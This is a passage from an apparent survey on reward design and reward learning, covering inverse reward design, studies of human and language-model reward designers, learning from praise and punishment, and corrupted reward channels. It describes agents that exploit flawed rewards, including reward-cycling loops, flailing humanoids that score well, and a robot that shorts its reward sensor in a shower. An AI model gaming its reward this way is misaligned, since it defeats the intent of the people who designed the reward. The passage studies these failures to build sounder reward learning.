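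Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems no single reward fits best, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring the error by the numerical difference between rewards. Grass penalties of 0.99 and 1.01 differ by only 0.02, but with a step penalty of 1 they make different routes optimal. So an error bound of 0.02 is little use when the owner is almost indifferent between the routes, though it is enough to get her preference right if her grass penalty is 2.

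## When the designer does not design as the method assumes

IRD needs a theory of how the garden's owner writes rewards, though not of how she walks. It assumes that her proxy probably made the robot behave well in the environment where she designed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated the proxies for Lavaland themselves, so their experiment could not test this assumption. Other researchers have since observed people designing rewards and, more recently, language models doing the same.

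### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour each to design a reward for a small task called Hungry Thirsty. Participants also picked the learning algorithm and its settings. Each received $40, and the ten best results earned another $10.

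In this task, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can only eat when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

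One correct reward gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the experts wrote something more elaborate. Designers seem to favour such rewards in general. In a study of a simulated lunar lander in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants also chose rewards given along the way over rewards given only for the result.

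Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy under the simple reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The experts had to write a reward that worked for any placement, so 16 of them (53 per cent) failed to express the task.

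One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water goes hungry but collects nearly 0.5 per step. If the food is 3 steps away, an agent that walks back and forth earns, by a rough calculation, about 0.67 per step. If the food is 9 steps away, the agent spends most of its time walking and often gets thirsty before it arrives, so it earns only about 0.41. The best policy is then to stay at the water and never eat.

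Thinking aloud, 83 per cent of the experts described ranking the situations from best to worst and assigning numbers to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A learning algorithm maximises the total, so a fairly good situation that the agent can stay in forever may be worth more than an excellent one that takes effort to reach. Most of these experts were rating situations, whereas IRD assumes that a designer chooses her numbers for the behaviour they will produce.

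Many of the experts also ended up with a worse reward than one they had already tried. Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on every reward tried by the 22 people who had tried several and submitted one that passed with the food nearby. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), an earlier reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 fed steps out of a million with at least one algorithm. One person dropped a reward that kept an agent fed for about 138,000 steps and submitted one that kept it fed for about 1,000. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, since a designer may settle on a reward because it happens to suit her algorithm. With three algorithms and about four rewards per person, an earlier reward had several chances to win, so 68 per cent may overstate how common the problem is.

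### Failing in training and failing later

How much a flawed reward harms IRD depends on where the reward fails. A missing lava penalty does no harm in training. The agent therefore still learns that the garden's owner probably minds grass, and her true reward stays among the candidates a worst-case planner considers.

Suppose she minds grass but mistakenly sets the grass penalty to 0. The robot crosses the lawn in training, and the agent treats this as evidence of what she wanted. The probability that she minds grass falls from 0.5 to 0.119 if β is 1, and to about 1 in 22,000 if β is 5. The error grows with β because a higher β means the agent assumes she is more competent. If β is 5, a worst-case planner that samples a few hundred rewards from the posterior will almost certainly miss the true one and so fail to keep the robot off the grass.

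One defence of the assumption is that designers can see the failures that happen in training. An owner who watches the robot trample her lawn will presumably change the penalty. Booth and colleagues consider their results empirical support for IRD's view that a reward is an observation about the designer's goal and not a full specification of it. Eleven of their experts wrote rewards that worked with the food nearby and failed only in harder layouts, which fits this view fairly well.

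But five experts submitted rewards that failed even in the easiest layout, although they had trained at least three agents during the session. The other eleven are also less clear than they seem, because food and water moved to new random places each time a participant trained an agent. Some of them may have trained agents in a difficult layout, where the reward would have failed, and submitted it anyway. The task was small and participants had only an hour, so engineers with more time and more at stake may do better.

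### Language models that write and revise rewards

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published methods that share the same loop. A language model receives a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code, but not the simulator's own reward. It writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy on each candidate, evaluates the policies and usually keeps the best reward. The model then revises that reward using the results, and the loop repeats.

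In most of the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds, so one search trained 40 policies. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of the eight led to 89 per cent success and the worst to none.

An automated designer of this kind suits IRD better than a person does in one respect. The search log lists every candidate reward and the behaviour it produced, so nobody has to guess the choice set. However, the system chooses rewards by a score, and IRD would at best recover that score. If the score does not reflect what people want, the inferred reward will not either. Most of the methods in the comparison scored candidates by the simulator's original reward, which the paper calls the reference reward, or by a measure of task success. One used a vision-language model to judge images of the robot.

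Two of the paper's authors tested this by rating 257 video clips on whether the robot had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. Sixty-seven of the clips showed policies that had learned to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, two tasks from a collection called HumanoidBench. Nine of these policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural; some of the robots flailed frantically.

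To rule out the possibility that the learning algorithm had found strange solutions to a sound reward, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned a comparable reference reward. The walking reward combines upright posture, speed and low effort, and a robot can evidently score well on these without walking as a person would.

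The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it is weak evidence about what people in general find natural. The two agreed less about naturalness (a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about completion (0.83). But 70 of 73 ratings of the humanoid clips gave the lowest possible score for naturalness, and other raters would very likely also reject backward hopping as walking.

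This reward fails in the environment it was written for, as the boat-race score did, so an IRD agent given this reward would conclude that its designers probably wanted flailing.

Further rounds of revision do not necessarily bring a designer's reward closer to the reference reward. The researchers measured the distance between the two for the best reward of each round, ignoring differences due to potential shaping. Across 40 combinations of ten robot-arm tasks and four methods, this distance fell significantly between the first round and the last in 1 combination and rose in 10. Being closer to the reference reward also did not predict better performance. Revision improved the robot's behaviour without recovering the reference reward, so an agent should be careful about treating a designer's later drafts as clearer statements of her goal.

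In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) also give the language model video of the robot. In one task, a humanoid had to push a package with its hands. Early on, it delivered every package by leaning its torso against it. The model identified weak hand contact from the video and the reward logs, and rewrote the reward so that forward progress counted only while both hands touched the package. Ratings of how well the robot followed its instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka, an earlier method that revises rewards using only numerical statistics, reached 0.28. Over four humanoid tasks, the new method averaged 0.70 against Eureka's 0.47, though its success rate was slightly lower.

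These ratings came from another language model, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives reason to treat them cautiously. Its model judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies but much less accurate on good ones. Lee and colleagues' method, one of those compared, did not reliably produce natural behaviour on the humanoid tasks. Video also leaves out important information, such as force. One robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

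### How far ahead the designer was looking

IRD also assumes that the designer thought only about the training environment, so it learns nothing from a lava penalty of zero. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) relax this assumption and infer how far ahead a person was looking. In their simulation, an expert helps a beginner pick mushrooms. The beginner chooses one of three mushrooms in a patch the expert can see, then goes on to other patches alone.

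The expert can either tell the beginner which mushroom to pick or describe a feature, for example by saying that blue mushrooms are worth −2. She favours whatever will bring the beginner the most reward over *H* patches:

$$U = U_{\text{present}} + (H-1)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

The first term is the beginner's expected reward in the visible patch, and *U*<sub>future</sub> is the average expected reward over patches the beginner might meet later. *H* is the expert's horizon. When *H* is 1, only the visible patch matters, which corresponds to IRD's assumption.

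Experts with a short horizon often gave instructions or exaggerated. An expert might call spots valuable when they are not, to get the beginner to pick the right mushroom in the visible patch. When *H* was above 2, experts used only descriptions, which were more useful in other patches. A beginner who wrongly assumed a long horizon gave the exaggerations too much weight and did worse than one who took every statement literally. A beginner who inferred the horizon and the reward together drew more cautious conclusions and avoided this loss.

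The same approach applies to the owner's lava penalty. Suppose she could have written 0 or 6 and wrote 0. If *H* is 2, she also had in mind the second garden, where the robot can take 3 steps through lava or 7 steps on dry ground. β is 1, and both penalties are equally likely beforehand.

| Horizon the agent assumes | P(*l* = 6) after she writes 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.108 |
| 1 or 2, equally likely | 0.295 |

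Assuming a horizon of 2 is dangerous if the designer never thought of lava, while assuming a horizon of 1 ignores a deliberate decision if she did. The agent can compromise by staying uncertain about the horizon, but the result then depends heavily on its initial guess, because her zero for lava raises the probability of the longer horizon only from 0.5 to 0.524. The mushroom expert reveals more about the horizon, since the choice between an instruction and a description is itself a clue. Sumers and colleagues simulated their experts, however, so this doesn't show whether real people choose their words this way.

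### Rewards written to help the learner

A designer may also write a reward without meaning it to state her goal. Satinder Singh and colleagues distinguished the reward an agent maximises from the fitness by which its designer judges the result. They found that limited agents sometimes achieved higher fitness when the reward they maximised differed from it.

In the original version of Hungry Thirsty, they trained an agent on each of many candidate rewards and kept the reward whose agent accumulated the most fitness. The winning reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. It makes drinking slightly worthwhile even for a hungry agent, which helps because the agent has to drink before it can eat. Anyone who read these numbers as what the designer wants would also conclude that she prefers a fed agent to be thirsty,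 when she only cares whether it is fed.

IRD can handle such a reward in principle, because it considers the behaviour the reward produces and its agent model can describe a limited learner. But the model has to match the learner the designer used. One reward that Booth and colleagues tested kept an agent fed on about 24 per cent of its training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 3 per cent with 0.99. If a designer used 0.8 and was satisfied with the result, an IRD agent that assumed 0.99 would conclude that she was satisfied with an agent that was rarely fed.

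This was one of many such cases. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed with them, once for each of the two discount factors. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

A wrong discount factor also led the IRL algorithm to a wrong conclusion about the owner's loans. Nobody can look up how much a person discounts the future, but a designer can record the discount factor her software uses, along with the algorithm and the length of training. Using that record takes a lot of compute, however, because evaluating each proxy the designer did not choose may require a full training run.

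### A separate reward for each environment

Many of the experts' rewards failed because a single set of numbers had to work wherever the food was. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan instead let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, a method they call independent reward design. If *w̃ᵢ* is her proxy for environment *Mᵢ*, the posterior over true rewards is

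$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

Each factor in the product is the IRD likelihood for one environment. Multiplying them assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's choice in one environment is independent of her choice in another.

Suppose the owner writes a grass penalty of 2 for the first garden and leaves the lava penalty at 0. For the second garden, which has lava but no grass, she writes a lava penalty of 6 and leaves the grass penalty at 0. Each proxy works in its own garden. Averaging the two proxies gives penalties of 1 for grass and 3 for lava. With these penalties, the two routes tie in the first garden, and the robot goes through the lava in the second.

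Multiplying the likelihoods avoids this, because neither zero affects the robot's behaviour in the garden she wrote it for. The posterior probability is 0.881 that she minds grass and 0.980 that she minds lava. The average penalties under this posterior are about 1.8 for grass and 5.9 for lava, and a robot that uses them takes the right route in both gardens.

Ratner and colleagues compared their method, in which a designer writes a separate reward for each environment, with the usual process of tuning one reward for all the environments at once. Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid worlds. Another 60 tuned a simulated robot arm, setting four weights for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both processes. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and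 led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Participants also found separate rewards much easier to write.

Some of this benefit could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, because a robot in the usual process follows the designer's reward without any inference. Applying IRD-style inference to the single reward did reduce regret in the grid worlds, but separate rewards still did significantly better there and with the arm.

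In further grid-world experiments, the method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, the trade-offs were simple under either process, and with all five, the designer had to balance every weight each time anyway. The method lowered regret for sets of three, five, seven and nine environments, but the time it saved was significant only for the set of five.

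When very few rewards produce the right route in an environment, a designer needs longer to find one, but the one she finds is more informative. Regret in new environments was significantly lower after training on these difficult environments.

The participants saw the route the robot was supposed to take and tuned the reward to reproduce it. This let the researchers compare the results with a known true reward, but it also made bad behaviour in training easy to notice. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually have to decide for themselves what good behaviour looks like.

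The method is also vulnerable to mistakes that a designer repeats, such as ranking situations without thinking about how rewards add up. If the owner minds the robot crossing grass but writes proxies that send it across the lawn in five gardens, and each crossing lowers the true reward by 2, the combined odds against the true reward function are about 22,000 to one with β at 1. A single such mistake gives the same odds with β at 5.

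### Choosing which rewards the designer compares

In the short lists that Mindermann and colleagues have the designer choose from, the agent decides which rewards to include. Like Reward-EIG in active IRL, it looks for the highest expected information gain about her reward:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about which reward she will pick. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her true reward *r*, so it measures the randomness in her choices.

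In the first garden, suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the owner minds grass or doesn't. If it offers penalties of 0 and 2, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about her answer, of which 0.53 bits comes from randomness in her choice, so the gain is 0.47 bits. If it offers penalties of 2 and 3, it is just as uncertain about her answer, but both penalties produce the long route, so she picks at random and the gain is zero.

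Asking the designer to choose from short lists of proxies can reveal more than asking her for the best proxy overall. If there are five proxies with different results and the designer never errs, asking for her favourite has only five possible answers. Asking her to compare them in pairs can reveal which of 120 possible rankings is hers.

Short lists also give some protection against proxies that fail in training. Suppose the agent offers the owner grass penalties of 0 and 0.5, both of which send the robot across the lawn. Whichever she picks, the agent doesn't conclude that she likes the short route, because she had no better option. She can also watch what the robot does with each reward before answering, so she doesn't have to predict the effect of each penalty.

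There are too many possible lists of rewards to check them all, so the algorithm starts with a random reward and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the information gain. In tests, this worked as well as searching 10,000 random lists. In another version, the designer receives a reward with most of its weights filled in and sets only the remaining one or few. The agent chooses which weights to leave open and can also adjust the fixed ones to make her answer more informative.

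Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a flight-booking task and a navigation task, each with 20 features. After as few as five answers, even small lists of random rewards produced less regret in new environments than IRD with the full set of proxies. Longer lists were more useful at first, but once the agent had mostly found the best behaviour in training, it needed targeted comparisons between inferior behaviours. Lists chosen for their information gain did substantially better than random ones. The agent could also learn true rewards in which features interacted, even though every proxy it offered was a plain weighted sum of features.

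The simulated designers followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, with β at 0.5, and the agent's inference used the same formula and value. The designers chose from long lists as reliably as from short ones. Mindermann and colleagues suggest testing real designers on the different kinds of questions.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) removes the need for people to write weights. The designer lists her objectives and repeatedly asks why each one matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding road works, for example, are both ways to save time. She then finds something measurable for each underlying objective, and an algorithm removes redundant measurements. To set the weights, she compares pairs of invented trajectories chosen by another algorithm. Each answer rules out all the weights inconsistent with it, and the algorithm chooses each pair to cut the remaining possibilities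 roughly in half. This is efficient, but unlike Boltzmann choice it makes no allowance for error, so one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights.

Learning about lava still requires an environment that contains it. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes new environments in which the current reward may lead to bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise it. In one study, 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. The researchers judged the results by counting seven kinds of unwanted behaviour, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. Such a system can only propose environments that its simulator can generate, so someone still has to think of including lava in the simulator.

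## Rewards and punishments given one at a time

A proxy reward gives a number for every situation, including those the robot never reaches. People who train dogs, children or robots usually respond to one behavior at a time, with praise, a treat or a scolding. Each response is a reward label, which is a single number or verdict attached to one state, action or trajectory.

Labels cover only what the learner has done, so if a robot has never been on the lawn, its owner has never labelled grass. People also give labels while the learner is still changing. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person always responds some time after the action, and that the response may refer to one state or to a whole sequence. A standard reinforcement learner also adds up the labels' numerical values, but the person may not have meant them to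 be added.

### Training a virtual dog

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested two accounts of what people mean when they reward or punish a learner. In the first, rewards are incentives, and the teacher expects the learner to collect as many as it can. In the second, they are messages, and the teacher gives a treat to tell the learner that it made the right move. Both accounts predict the same rewards and punishments when the learner has only one choice to make, such as which lever to press, so distinguishing them required a task with several steps.

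A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a grid of nine tiles, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden. The dog should go up twice and then right twice, staying out of the garden.

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, and the dog walks in a circle.

| Move | Label |
|---|---|
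| Up the path | +1 |
| Up the path | +1 |
| Right, along the path | +1 |
| Down, into the garden | −1 |
| Down, still in the garden | −1 |
| Left, out of the garden and back to the start | +1 |
| Total | +2 |

Each label is sensible on its own, but the dog gains 2 on every lap. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight home is worth 3.44 and circling forever is worth 4.09. With a discount factor of 0.99, the figures are 3.94 and 34.0. A dog that maximises reward will therefore never go home, while one that treats the labels as messages learns the right route. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. A teacher who wanted to provide incentives could remove the cycle by rewarding the steps along the path less or punishing the wrong turns more.

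In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online labelled 24 single moves, each made by a different dog. They used a slider that ran from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats" (+1). The researchers excluded one participant because of a technical error. The labels from the other 39 made the loop in the table worth +1.20 on average.

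These totals assume that a shock cancels out a treat, which a participant might not believe, so the researchers also asked what the dog would think of various mixtures, such as two scoldings and two praises. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 participants had made at least one loop attractive to the dog. Only 15 of them clearly labelled moves as right or wrong. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even a step backwards, so their dogs could earn rewards by pacing up and down.

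The slider mixed physical incentives with words, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half used only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and half used only scolding and praise. The result hardly changed. In the first group, 36 of 40 people created a loop, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

### Teachers who keep paying for the loop

A teacher might reward every step at first and stop once the dog knows the way. In the second set of experiments, each person trained one dog, which the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of the labels it received. When the dog walked the loop after two perfect days, 37 people gave it +0.67 on average. When it walked the loop after seven perfect days, another 41 people gave it +0.19 on average, which was not significantly different from zero. This second group still rewarded the correct steps along the path, at roughly 0.4 each.

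In the last three experiments, each with 180 people, the learners did respond to the labels. Some were reward-maximising algorithms and others treated each label as a sign of whether the move was correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but had much more trouble getting the reward maximisers to enter the house. Even so, people did not lower the rewards for the intermediate steps. The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse it tended to do at the task, because it was better at finding the loops. The pattern was similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud into the carpet. All the reward maximisers could learn the task, since simulated teachers taught it to them by rewarding arrival and punishing detours.

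These results are strong evidence that an agent shouldn't simply add up people's labels, but weaker evidence about what the teachers intended. Most of the reward designers observed by Booth and colleagues also rated situations without mentioning that rewards accumulate, though they knew they were programming a reward maximiser. Some dog trainers may likewise have intended to provide incentives and failed to foresee the loop. But people who are rewarded or punished do seem to look for a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

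### The same step, praised and then punished

The reward or punishment a person gives can also depend on who receives it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and for two rounds the dog behaved as described. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the labels participants gave its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

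| The dog in the first two rounds | Mean label in the third round | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen worse behavior praised the same step that others punished. No fixed reward function can explain this, because it would give the step a single value.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's labels approximate the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

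$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the learner's current policy, *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and following π afterwards, and *V* is the value of following π from the start. Suppose the garden's owner minds the robot crossing her grass, so that the short route is worth −7 to her and the long one −5, and a third route through her flowerbed is worth −12. If the robot nearly always tramples the flowers, the short route has an advantage of about +5, and she praises the robot for taking it. Once the robot nearly always takes the long route, the short one has an advantage of about −2, and she punishes the robot for taking it.

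The experiment supports the direction of this effect more than it supports the formula. The formula gives a label of zero to an alright dog that behaves as usual, but this dog got the lowest average label. Its difference from the good dog was not significant. Perhaps people expected the alright dog to have improved after two rounds of training.

### Learning from advantages

If labels are advantages, a known family of algorithms can use them directly. In an actor-critic method, one component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. MacGlashan and colleagues let the person replace the critic, and they call the result Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. After each label *f*, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

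$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)$$

where α is a learning rate. A positive label makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

For example, suppose a robot chooses between the long and short routes, and θ is the log odds of taking the long one. It begins at even odds, so its average result is −6 and the long route has an advantage of +1. With α at 1, one label of +1 for taking it raises θ by 0.5 and the probability of the long route to 0.62. Once that probability reaches 0.9, the average result is −5.2, the advantage is 0.2, and a label of 0.2 raises θ by only 0.02. The owner can praise less and less without undoing what the robot has learned. If her labels equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum. But she cannot see the policy and has to estimate it from what the robot does.

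An earlier algorithm, TAMER, treats labels as samples of a fixed function. It learns to predict the label for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted label. MacGlashan and colleagues compared TAMER with COACH on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made between 6 and 24 decisions in the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds a person typically takes to respond. COACH therefore applied each label to the action taken six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it.

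COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one scenario, the trainer taught TAMER to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, then taught it to drive forward near a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove off, because one reward was less than TAMER had predicted for staying and so lowered its estimate. The trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies COACH was built for, so the comparison shows that COACH can work but not how well it would work with ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to the game Minecraft, where the agent learned from raw pixels.

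For a fixed policy, the advantage of a move equals its true reward plus γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*), averaged over the possible next states *s′*. This is potential shaping with *V* as the potential, and the added terms cancel around a loop. Labels that measured advantage relative to one unchanging policy would therefore make a loop profitable only if the true reward did. The dog trainers' labels made the loop profitable even though the true reward did not, so they can't all have been advantages relative to the same policy.

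### Praise as evidence about the reward

COACH learns a policy and never estimates the true reward. If the owner moves her robot to a garden with lava, it has no reward from which to plan a new route. Jeon and colleagues offer a way to get from labels to a reward, using their idea that feedback is a choice between options that stand for robot behaviour. The person can give +1 or −1. Choosing +1 stands for the trajectory the robot took, and choosing −1 stands for the one she expected:

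$$P(+1 \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{robot}})}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{robot}})} + e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{expected}})}}$$

Suppose the robot takes the long route through the original garden when the owner expected the short one, and she gives it +1. With β at 1, the probability that she minds grass rises from 0.5 to 0.881, just as it would if the agent had seen her walk the long route.

The inference depends on knowing what she expected. If she thought the robot would wander over the paving for 15 steps, the long route is better than she expected whether or not she minds grass, so her praise is not evidence about grass. An agent that assumes she expected the short route still computes 0.881. As with the locked gate, the agent is wrong about the alternative to what it saw.

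If the robot does exactly what the person giving feedback expected, the formula makes praise and punishment equally likely. That doesn't fit the people who saw their dog perform perfectly for seven days and kept rewarding it. Real praise seems to depend both on how behavior compares with expectations and on plain approval, but the formula covers only the comparison.

### Three readings of one label

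An agent could also treat a label as a sometimes incorrect measurement of the true reward. Suppose the owner's handset sends +1 when the robot takes the better of the two routes and −1 otherwise, but a faulty radio link reverses one label in ten. A +1 for the long route then raises the probability that she minds grass from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Reading of "+1" for the long route | What the agent does with it | How it can go wrong |
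|---|---|---|
| A quantity to maximise | Looks for behaviour that collects more of them | It finds a profitable loop |
| A comparison with expectation | Raises P(*g* = 2) to 0.881 if she expected the short route | She expected something else |
| A noisy measurement | Raises P(*g* = 2) to 0.9 if the link reverses one label in ten | The link always fails in the same place |

If the link fails independently each time, three labels of +1 raise the probability to 0.9986. If instead there is a one-in-ten chance that a metal fence along the long route reverses every label the robot receives there, any number of labels from that route carries no more information than one. A better model of the owner doesn't help either, because she judged correctly and pressed the right button.

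### A robot in the shower

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study errors that depend on where the agent is. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They describe such problems with a Markov decision process that has a true reward for each state and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. The function can differ from state to state. (Their definition also covers badly designed rewards, such as the score in the boat race.)

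Their first result is that no agent can do well if the corruption could take any form. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either the sensor works, or it reverses both readings and the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot receives the same readings in both cases, so it must behave the same way. If it spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower and the rest in the kitchen, it earns 70 in the first case and 30 in the second. The two totals add up to 100 however it divides its time, so it can guarantee at most 50.

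The general proof uses the same pairing. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every true reward *R* has an opposite, 1 − *R*, and some corruption function makes the two look identical to the agent. The agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy, whatever the agent does.

An agent can lose nearly all the available reward even when most readings are right. Everitt and colleagues show this for environments where at most a fixed number of states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and good states are plentiful. The result applies both to an agent that maximises the observed reward and to a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Once the Bayesian agent has seen every state, it settles in the one that looks best given its prior, but in another possible environment with the same readings, that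 state is corrupt. If 100 states might be corrupt and the limit on corrupt states is at least two, the average loss can approach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This is a worst case, but it means that being uncertain about the reward doesn't protect an agent unless it also has some way to check the readings.

### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

A reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can contradict a false reading. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

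The smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or one reading could be false and they could be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. Now suppose that in each state the agent receives a report on the rewards of both states, and both reports give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The reports could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can be sure they are right.

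More generally, let *q* be the largest number of states that can be corrupt. The agent can learn the whole true reward in finite expected time if, for every state, it can observe that state's reward from either

- at least one state known to be safe, or
- more than 2*q* different states.

In the second case it takes a majority vote. If *q* is 2 and five states provide reports, at most two reports are false and the other three agree. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. Under these conditions, the Bayesian agent's average loss per step shrinks to zero.

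Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition unless there is no corruption. Careful human evaluations can meet the first if the agent receives them back in the laboratory. Stories can meet the second, since people can tell a story about any state almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because her action mainly shows how she compares the states she can reach from where she is. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two states, in one of which the agent always sees the person apparently choosing to stay. Either she likes that state, or the agent misperceives her there and she is trying to leave. Nothing the agent can observe from the other state shows which is true, so an agent that considers misperception less likely stays for good. They add that this takes a more elaborate setup than fooling a reinforcement learner, so agents that learn by watching people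 may be less vulnerable.

A written proxy should do well by this standard, because the designer supplies it before the robot gets near the shower and a short circuit there can't change it. But the theorem also requires reports from safe states to be true, and a proxy that leaves out lava is wrong about lava wherever the agent reads it. Everitt and colleagues say that errors from irrational people or mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

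Without other evidence, they suggest that the agent pick at random from all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, rather than choose the state with the highest. Taylor introduced this idea as quantilisation. If one of 1,000 states is corrupt and good states are plentiful, the best threshold in their analysis is about 0.97, which leaves at least 32 states to choose from. The robot then has at most about a 3 per cent chance of ending up in the shower, and its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. The guarantee requires that good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones and that the agent can stay in the state it picks.

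A majority vote is harder to justify when the reports are people's praise and punishment. Its use assumes that disagreement between reports is a sign of corruption, but MacGlashan and colleagues found that people label the same step differently as their view of the learner changes. A robot trained over several weeks might get praise for an action early on and punishment for it later, even if the channel carrying the labels worked perfectly. Before counting votes, the robot would have to work out what its owner expected of it each time.

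## When a demonstration and a stated reward disagree

An agent may have two kinds of evidence about one person that support different rewards. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. An algorithm that learns from language would confidently infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from behaviour would confidently infer that she prefers cake. One of these algorithms has a wrong model of Alice. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake in weak moments.

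### Multiplying the likelihoods

The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. Suppose the agent assumes that Alice names the food she wants 99 per cent of the time and eats it 80 per cent of the time. She says "toast", and her next ten snacks are nine cakes and one toast.

| What she wants | Chance she says "toast" | Chance of these ten snacks | Product |
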